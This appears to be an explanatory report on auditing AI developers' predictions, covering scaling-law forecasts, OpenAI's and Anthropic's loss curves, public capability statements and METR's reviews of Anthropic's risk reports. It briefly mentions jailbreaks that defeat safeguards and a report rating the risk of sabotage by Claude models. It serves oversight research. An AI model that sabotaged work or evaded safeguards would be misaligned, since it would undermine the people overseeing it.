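# Retrospective public audits of AI developers' predictions about capability and risk

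## What is a retrospective audit of predictions, and what would it check at an AI company?

A retrospective audit of predictions is a published comparison of what an organisation predicted with what happened, including an explanation of the errors. Central banks publish such comparisons for their economic forecasts, and so do fiscal councils, the independent public bodies that make or check a government's economic and budget forecasts. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, also rely on predictions. Before Anthropic, OpenAI or Google pays for a large training run, its staff estimate how good the resulting model will be. They also estimate when their models will acquire dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and how much harm a model could do after its public release.

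### The terms

A forecast is a statement, made in advance, about a value or an event that nobody can yet observe. The outturn is the value that people finally observe. The forecast error is the outturn minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Suppose that a developer forecasts how four successive models will score on a fixed programming test:

| Model | Forecast | Outturn | Forecast error (points) |
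|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| B | 75% | 80% | +5 |
| C | 80% | 86% | +6 |
| D | 84% | 83% | −1 |

The forecasts' average error, one measure of their accuracy, is 5 points when the signs are ignored. With the signs kept, it is +4.5 points. Bias is a tendency of forecast errors to lie in one direction, and nearly all of this developer's inaccuracy looks like bias toward underrating its own models. Four models are too few to be sure, though, because a fair coin tossed four times has a five in eight chance of landing on the same side at least three times.

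A forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it with the information available when it was made. If a smaller trial version of model A had already scored 74% when the developer forecast 70% for the full version, the forecast was inefficient, whatever the full version later scored. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) examines accuracy, bias and efficiency.

Forecasts stated as probabilities need another measure, calibration, because no single outcome refutes a 70% chance. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen.

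Finally, a conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumptions hold. The forecast for model A might have assumed a certain amount of computing power. If the developer then used twice as much, an auditor has to work out whether the 8-point error came from that change or from the staff's poor understanding of their models.

### Scaling, capability and risk

Scaling predictions forecast how a training run will perform. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. To forecast loss, developers train a series of small models, fit a formula (a scaling law) that relates loss to the computing power, data or model size used in training, and extend the curve to the large model they plan to build. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026)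 calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore forecast loss almost perfectly and still misjudge what the finished model can do.

Here is a hypothetical scaling prediction that an outsider could grade: "If we train the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on the data set we fixed on 1 March, its loss on our reserved text will lie between 1.50 and 1.54, with 80% confidence." The auditor would check that the training run used the stated number of operations and data set, then see whether the loss fell within the predicted range.

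Capability predictions concern what models will be able to do and when. Developers publish them, but in loose terms. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its upcoming models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By August 2026 OpenAI had assessed several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold of its safety policy. The warning came true, but it gave no date or numerical probability, so nobody can tell whether the models reached that level sooner or later than the company expected. Google said its Gemini models could reach a critical level of cyber ability in the "next few months", as quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. That statement gives a rough date, but "could" is compatible with any outcome.

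A gradable version, again invented, would be "There is a 60% chance that by 30 June 2027 one of our models will complete at least 20 of the 40 tasks in our sealed network-intrusion test without human help."

Risk predictions concern how likely harm is and how well safeguards will work. They are harder to write than capability predictions because they combine a claim about the model with claims about the people who might misuse it. A company might write, "With the present filters, there is a 10% chance that, within a year of release, someone outside the company will report a jailbreak that makes the model answer half the questions on our biological-weapons list." A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards.

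Some real statements come close to this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic marked the goal as completed in October 2026. The goal can be graded because it has a date and a test, although Anthropic did the grading itself. The company's stated "moderate confidence" in success can't be used to check calibration because it is not a number.

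### How an audit differs from tests, compliance reviews and incident reports

An evaluation, or test of a model, measures what the model does now. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success at a task sets a lower bound on what the system can do. It is much less clear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. An audit would compare earlier predictions with these test results, so any faults in the tests would also affect the audit. If testers bring out only part of a model's ability, a forecast that was too low will look right.

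Compliance reviews check whether a company followed its own rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a third party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic kept its main procedural commitments. This review covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a developer could follow every required procedure and still have badly misjudged the danger.

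Incident reports are indispensable for learning what went wrong, but they can't be used alone to check a developer's calibration, because they leave out the accidents it thought possible that never happened. If a developer gave each of twenty possible accidents a 10% chance and two of them happened, its forecasts would be well calibrated, but the incident reports would cover only the two accidents.

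### What depends on the predictions

Frontier developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger protection. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Safeguards that must be ready while a model is in training have to be based on a prediction of what it will be able to do, because the finished model does not yet exist.

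OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026, when preliminary test results for a coming model, Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and applied its strictest security to work on Astra. It took these steps partly because of its judgement about Astra and partly because of a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

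OpenAI wrote that the measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A forecast that overstates the danger wastes money and time on this scale, while one that understates it leaves safeguards unbuilt when they are needed.

Anthropic has gone further by letting a prediction meet one of its thresholds. One way to reach its threshold for automated research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The policy defines doubling as two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, if a normal year improves the effective scale of training 9-fold, a year at the doubled rate improves it 81-fold.

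Anthropic declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November for its sale of shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a company might want to act on expectation because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time test scores show it. But outsiders cannot judge the decision without the forecasts, and Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or state the size or date of the expected acceleration. Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

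### Two proposals for checking what developers claim to know

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a way to check a developer's foresight without waiting months for events. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the post as its author's own views. Users put a released model into far more situations than any tester can try, so Chan's "prediction evaluation" checks whether the developer can use the tests it has run to predict how the model will behave in tests it hasn't run.

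The worked example is a hypothetical licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing a high-risk model. The developer submits the model and its own test results, which the regulator uses to build new tests with the same category of task but a wider variety of inputs. The regulator then places the developer in a monitored environment where nobody can run the new tests on the model, and gives it a detailed description of them. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each test, and the regulator compares these predictions with the model's actual results.

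A developer that does little better than chance probably does not understand how its results carry over to new conditions. Chan suggests that the regulator could then ask for more extensive tests, attach conditions such as closer monitoring, or block release or further training until the developer predicts better. Chan puts chance at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, which seems too easy a standard. If the model fails nine of every ten tests, a developer can score 90% by always predicting failure. Chan also suggests a baseline that would better address this problem. The regulator could put the same questions to a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used in training, and require the developer to predict more accurately than the group.

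Chan acknowledges that a developer unsure how far its results generalize could just run more tests instead of making predictions. It is also possible that nobody predicts such results well, in which case a regulator would learn little from repeating the exercise for every developer. Underestimating a model's abilities is probably the worse mistake, but penalizing it more heavily gives developers a reason to overstate them. To counter this, Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the answer, or looking for consistent overestimation across several rounds.

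The regulator sets the questions, so the developer cannot choose flattering ones, and the answers arrive quickly. A retrospective audit lacks both advantages, but it examines the predictions that the company used to decide what to train and release.

In 2024, researchers proposed that regulators require AI developers to declare and justify the assumptions behind their safety cases. Passing a test for dangerous abilities supports a claim of safety only if the developer has thought of all the serious ways the model could do harm, the test tasks fairly represent real ones, and the testers drew out what the model can really do. Forecasts about future models rest on assumptions too. Under the proposal, development would stop if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justification was inadequate. The researchers also hold that nobody can at present justify many of these assumptions well,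 so the second condition, read literally, could halt a good deal of current work.

An auditor could use the declarations even without the halt. For example, if a developer writes that a model which fails a certain laboratory quiz cannot help a novice make a pathogen, an auditor can look for evidence against that claim a year later.

### The question

Transformer reports calls for frontier developers to share forecasts and more detailed projections of risk. A retrospective audit would add a second step, in which developers regularly publish how those predictions compared with what happened.

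A good answer has to address whether forecasters learn from the audit, as the Bank of England hopes to, or merely document their mistakes, and whether the public would have grounds to believe the result. Anthropic already publishes Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes them but observes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained to Transformer that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". Even with an honest grader, a company that expects embarrassment could undermine an audit by predicting vaguely or not writing its predictions down.

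Secrecy is a serious obstacle. METR saw confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for future models. How much a public audit could disclose therefore depends largely on how quickly old forecasts stop being useful to rivals.

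An audit can also take a lot of work. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's evaluation followed "substantial investment by Bank staff". The Bank was judging forecasts of inflation, output growth, wage growth and unemployment, which it could compare with official statistics. For many of its predictions, an AI developer would have to measure the outcomes itself.

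## How accurate have developers' predictions of scaling and capability been?

The best-documented prediction by a frontier developer is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, which the company made long before it finished training the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI extrapolated a scaling law to the full run from much smaller models trained in the same way.

### Predicting GPT-4

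The formula was L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where C is the computing power used in training and L(C) is the model's final loss. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much computing power OpenAI used, because nobody can fully predict text. For example, a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason. The constant a scales the rest of the loss, and b, which is negative, sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

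In an invented example, the full run counts as one unit of computing power, with a = 0.4, b = −0.1 and c = 0.8. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of that computing power would have a loss of 1.80, and the full model 1.20. A run ten times larger than the full one would only reduce the loss to 1.12, because each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a fifth of the loss above c. The extrapolation is also sensitive to b. If the staff had fitted the curve to the same small model with b = −0.09, they would have predicted a loss of 1.24 for the full run.

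OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Staff made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without looking at partial results. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

The staff also forecast GPT-4's performance on problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The formula was −E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ, where α and k are positive constants and E is the average over a group of problems. The logarithm makes early progress visible. Improving from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred raises the pass rate by less than one percentage point, but it changes the log pass rate as much as improving from 10%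 to 100% does.

The small models used for this forecast were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information from before it started. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

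This was a real forecast that was checked against a real result, but the method works only for problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero. It therefore can't predict skills that small models lack entirely, and the most worrying surprises would come from those skills. OpenAI also didn't disclose how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders can't repeat the fit, and it chose which forecasts to publish after it knew how they had turned out.

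On one task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolating from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. The test question then describes, say, a good bet that lost, and the right answer is still yes. Earlier models did worse as they grew, apparently because the larger ones were more confident in the misleading pattern, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

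OpenAI wrote that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped other developers would do the same. It set no date for this, and it could register predictions internally without publishing them.

### Why loss is easier to forecast than task scores

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers calculate loss, also called log-perplexity. For example, they give a model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows, "chocolate". They do this for every word or word fragment in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right word, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

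Every word in the text contributes to that average, so slightly better guesses improve it slightly. A task score may give no credit for partial success. If a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A smooth improvement in the model can therefore produce a steep rise in its score, and a forecaster has to know where that rise begins.

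Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models place on the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 40%, it gets the question right only if no wrong answer is above 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change, and loss on ordinary text is little help with that.

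Lourie, Hu and Cho pooled existing data for *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change how scores grew with scale. GPT-4's HumanEval result may therefore have been one of the easier cases to predict, although OpenAI's care over the metric probably helped too.

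Task scores are also noisier. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of model designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025 to see which had contributed more to pretraining progress. Because they varied the training data, they could not fairly compare the models by loss on one fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. The benchmarks added noise, which they tried to reduce by repeating runs from different random starting points. At their scale, better data had brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. A scaling law fitted to models trained on last year's data could therefore go out of date even if the models' design stayed the same.

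Small trial runs can also mislead because a design's efficiency advantage can change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that judged the design on small runs alone would see it do better or worse than expected in the large one.

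Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much recent progress happened without a fall in loss. The study used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among reasoning models with the same loss, the index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a developer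 that knew its future losses exactly would still need another way to forecast about half of its progress.

### The loss records of 2026

OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposes perplexity as a yardstick for those measures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

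The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, plots 13 OpenAI models by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on the fitting method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

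The old trend was never strong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within about four months of each other, and the gap of 0.08 between them is as large as three and a half years of decline at 0.022 a year. After GPT-4, the curve was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from the later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

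Several people doubt that the break means what it seems to. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected the losses for this. The test set is OpenAI's own code, so loss on it could also have fallen partly because the company put more code into its training data.

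The LessWrong user gw accepts the numbers but offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power in quick succession. This is a guess based on public remarks, and gw calls it the null hypothesis to beat. If gw is right, progress would slow once the backlog ran out, so extending the recent trend into 2027 would overestimate progress, whereas extending the earlier trend underestimated it.

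Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026, in the article by Kaplan, its chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's, in part because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so the levels are not directly comparable. Kaplan adds that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable but barely changed their loss.

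The general measures of capability show no break in early 2026. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their capability comes from this skill and how much from pretraining. Until this is settled, a forecaster who has predicted a steep fall in loss does not know what it implies about the model's abilities.

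Someone who extended the old trend in February 2026 would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02 over the next nine months. At the new rate, it fell by almost 0.12. The predicted loss would therefore have been about 0.10 too high, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI's staff may not have made this mistake. Their scaling laws relate loss to computing power, while METR's lines relate it to time. If OpenAI trained a much larger model in March than in December, the line over time would have a break in it even if the scaling law had predicted both losses perfectly. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether the break came from greater computing power or from a departure from the scaling law. An auditor would also need the loss that the staff predicted before each run, because the 13 points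 are actual losses and cannot show on their own whether OpenAI was surprised.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news, and thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the new rate and would take nearly three years at the old one. An auditor could easily check when OpenAI reaches that range, but it would be harder to judge whether the capabilities that come with it are transformative, since nobody has written down which ones to look for. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

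### Five public statements about capability

Developers rarely attach dates to what they expect their models to do. These five statements are among the more specific ones.

| Who and when | Wording | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Forecast |
| Anthropic, to the US government, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Forecast |
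| OpenAI, June 2025 | "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology" | Forecast without a date |
| Google, 2025 | Revisions "in the next few months could lead to a model that reaches" its cyber threshold | Warning of a possibility |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | Goal |

Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on 10 March 2025, so the deadline was 10 September. He said AI would be writing 90% of "the code", without limiting this to any company. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had put the share of code written with AI at Google at well over 30%, and it is hard to believe that the whole software industry reached 90% five months later. On the natural reading, the forecast was wrong because its date was too early. In October Amodei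 said that the figure was true within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. That could well be right, but it is narrower than his March claim. It also leaves open whether AI counts as having written a line that it suggested and an engineer then rewrote.

Anthropic sent its written forecast of powerful AI to the White House's science office, which had asked for advice on AI policy. The document defines powerful AI by several properties, including intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, the ability to work alone on a task for hours, days or even weeks, and the ability to control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. The forecast window was still open in December 2026. AI's results in mathematics count in the forecast's favour, but mathematics is only one discipline. The wording also doesn't specify whether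 a system "emerges" when a company has it internally or when it goes on sale, or how to grade a model that has only some of the properties. Anthropic could still resolve most of these ambiguities by publishing a test before the window closes.

OpenAI's biology forecast came true four weeks later, on 17 July 2025, when the company released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company therefore decided for itself whether its forecast had come true. The forecast still counts as correct, but it was easy to make, because by June the staff were presumably already working with something close to the July model.

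Google's warning appeared in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had crossed an alert threshold that Google sets below the critical level to give itself time to prepare. In November 2025, Google reported that the next generation, Gemini 3 Pro, had still not reached the critical level. Google had warned only that this could happen, so the report does not refute the warning, which was still a useful reason to start building safeguards.

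Altman called his date for an automated intern an internal goal and added, "We may totally fail at this goal". A company can miss a goal because its staff misjudged the difficulty, deliberately aimed high, or moved people and computers to something else. Meeting a goal is equally ambiguous, because a company can weaken its criteria for success, and Altman did not say what an automated intern must be able to do. An auditor would also want to know the probability that the staff gave to reaching each goal when they set it.

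Developers occasionally reveal what they had expected. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in 2026, Pachocki told reporters that AI progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to the news summary site tokenfeed. This suggests he had expected faster progress, which fits the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve. He also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". Nobody outside OpenAI knows what he had expected in numbers, or whether his colleagues had expected the same.

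### Outsiders who publish their scores

People outside the companies have kept better records. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead, and the research organisation Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what happened. Most respondents worked in or near AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

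| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outturn | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
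| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

These forecasts were good for a year in which some scores rose from 2% to 40%, though they tended to underestimate the technology. The largest error among the benchmarks was in hacking. Few of the forecasters who explained their answers on it had extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

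The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its models' risk levels. They put 60% on a rise in cybersecurity and 65% on a rise in autonomy, and both happened. They put only 30% on a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that happened too. Many had argued, apparently correctly, that models would not invent truly new threats, but they had overlooked that a model could also reach the high level by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. OpenAI abolished a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could grade that question.

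The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 69 forecasts, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial hit counts as half. The report keeps the original wording of each forecast and explains every verdict, so readers can judge for themselves. It scored two of the ten forecasts in the most recent batch, from 2025, as hits and five as partial hits, so the grade for that batch depends mostly on how much credit partial hits get.

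Most of the report's misses were about timing. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this prediction a miss in 2024, but spending later passed that level. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the report scored lowest on investment and geopolitics, at 38%, and highest on what companies would do with the technology, at 75%.

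*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, erred mainly by predicting progress too early. It describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace it had forecast. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

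### Did developers beat the outsiders, or a straight line?

A baseline forecast is a simple prediction, such as the continuation of a trend, that a forecaster must beat to add anything useful. The best-known one comes from METR, which measured how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete, and found that this time horizon doubled every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* shows that the 2025 models o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each arrived one to three months ahead of that trend. *METR Time Horizons* gives a revised doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. At this rate the time horizon grows about 11-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

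Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI also looked for such an acceleration in four different measures and found it in three. The fourth allows models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting on which developers had not focused their training. Extending the pre-2024 trend would therefore have underestimated progress on most measures.

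Extrapolating trends can also overestimate progress. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates to predict how models would rank by users' preferences, then used that ranking to predict benchmark scores. It predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. The 421 human forecasters had predicted 88%, and the actual top score was 80.9%.

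There is almost no data for comparing developers' predictions with those of outside forecasters. The closest match is on whether OpenAI's models would reach a particular biological risk level. OpenAI predicted they would, while outsiders gave it a 30% chance. But OpenAI answered in June, and the outsiders answered around New Year, before the models in question existed. OpenAI also decides what the level is. Insiders should be more accurate under those conditions.

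OpenAI's scaling curve for GPT-4 is evidence that its staff can predict loss well, at least when they control the method and know the computing power. But this evidence comes from a single run, for a model released in 2023. OpenAI's forecasts for the 2026 runs, where a simple trend over time failed badly, are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff predicted the acceleration accurately or were surprised by it.

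The five public statements about capability are too few to show whether developers forecast it well. If all five could be graded, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time, and someone tossing a coin would get at least four right about a fifth of the time. Even with 69 forecasts, the State of AI Report's hit rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

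Waiting for more statements from developers will not help if the tests needed to check them become saturated first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its extended set of time-horizon tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had also noted, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement was becoming more difficult. A developer that forecasts a time horizon for 2028 needs to ensure that someone will be able to measure it.

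## What happened when outsiders checked a developer's risk assessments?

Outsiders can check far more when a developer gives them access, and Anthropic's case has the fullest record. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed parts of three of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR staff also spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Many of METR's criticisms concerned reasoning and evidence, because the assessments contained few predictions that later events could prove wrong.

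### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, depended on a prediction. It called for tests with a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed them would need at least six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Effective computing power counts better training methods as if they were extra hardware. In Anthropic's current example of a normal year, it grows ninefold, so a sixfold buffer would last a little under ten months. At twice that rate, the buffer would last about five months.

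To build such a test, staff have to know what a score today implies about ability at six times the scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its staff didn't know this, writing on its page of policy updates that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed their tests to establish the buffer and had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

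The admission was part of a review of the policy's first year, which also listed three procedural lapses. Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. They had replaced a specified test of autonomy, which arguably required a change to the policy, and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. Its reason for the buffer was that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, though it added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in the future.

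The next version of the policy dropped the buffer. Anthropic instead asked staff for "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how wide the gap to a threshold should be. That description was fair, since task scores grow erratically with scale, but the change meant that Anthropic no longer made a prediction that someone could later check.

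### What the current policy requires

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly released model, plus any internal model that is significantly riskier than earlier ones because of misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) or automated research. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether a capability threshold has been crossed.

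Each report must also review the past. The policy lists three subjects for this:

- cases in which safeguards changed, or departed from what the previous report described, and how this affected the overall risk;
- decisions to use powerful new models inside the company between reports, and whether these "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information";
- changes to the company's safety goals, and any goals it missed.

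The list does not include a comparison of earlier estimates with outcomes. Suppose Anthropic reports in March that its models are far from a threshold, then releases a model in July that crosses it. If the safeguards stayed the same, the company met its goals, and nobody used the new model internally before the July report, Anthropic could satisfy all three items without mentioning what it had expected in March. The second item comes closest to an audit, since it is hard to judge an old decision without asking what people believed when they made it.

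Comparison is also limited because the reports mostly rate models that already exist. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would like them to project the risk from future models too. Anthropic did something like this in a 2025 pilot report, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines. The company rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as "very low but not negligible", and argued that the rating would also hold for future models within a specified scope. To grade this conditional forecast, someone would list the later models within that scope and check whether anything learned about them contradicts the rating.

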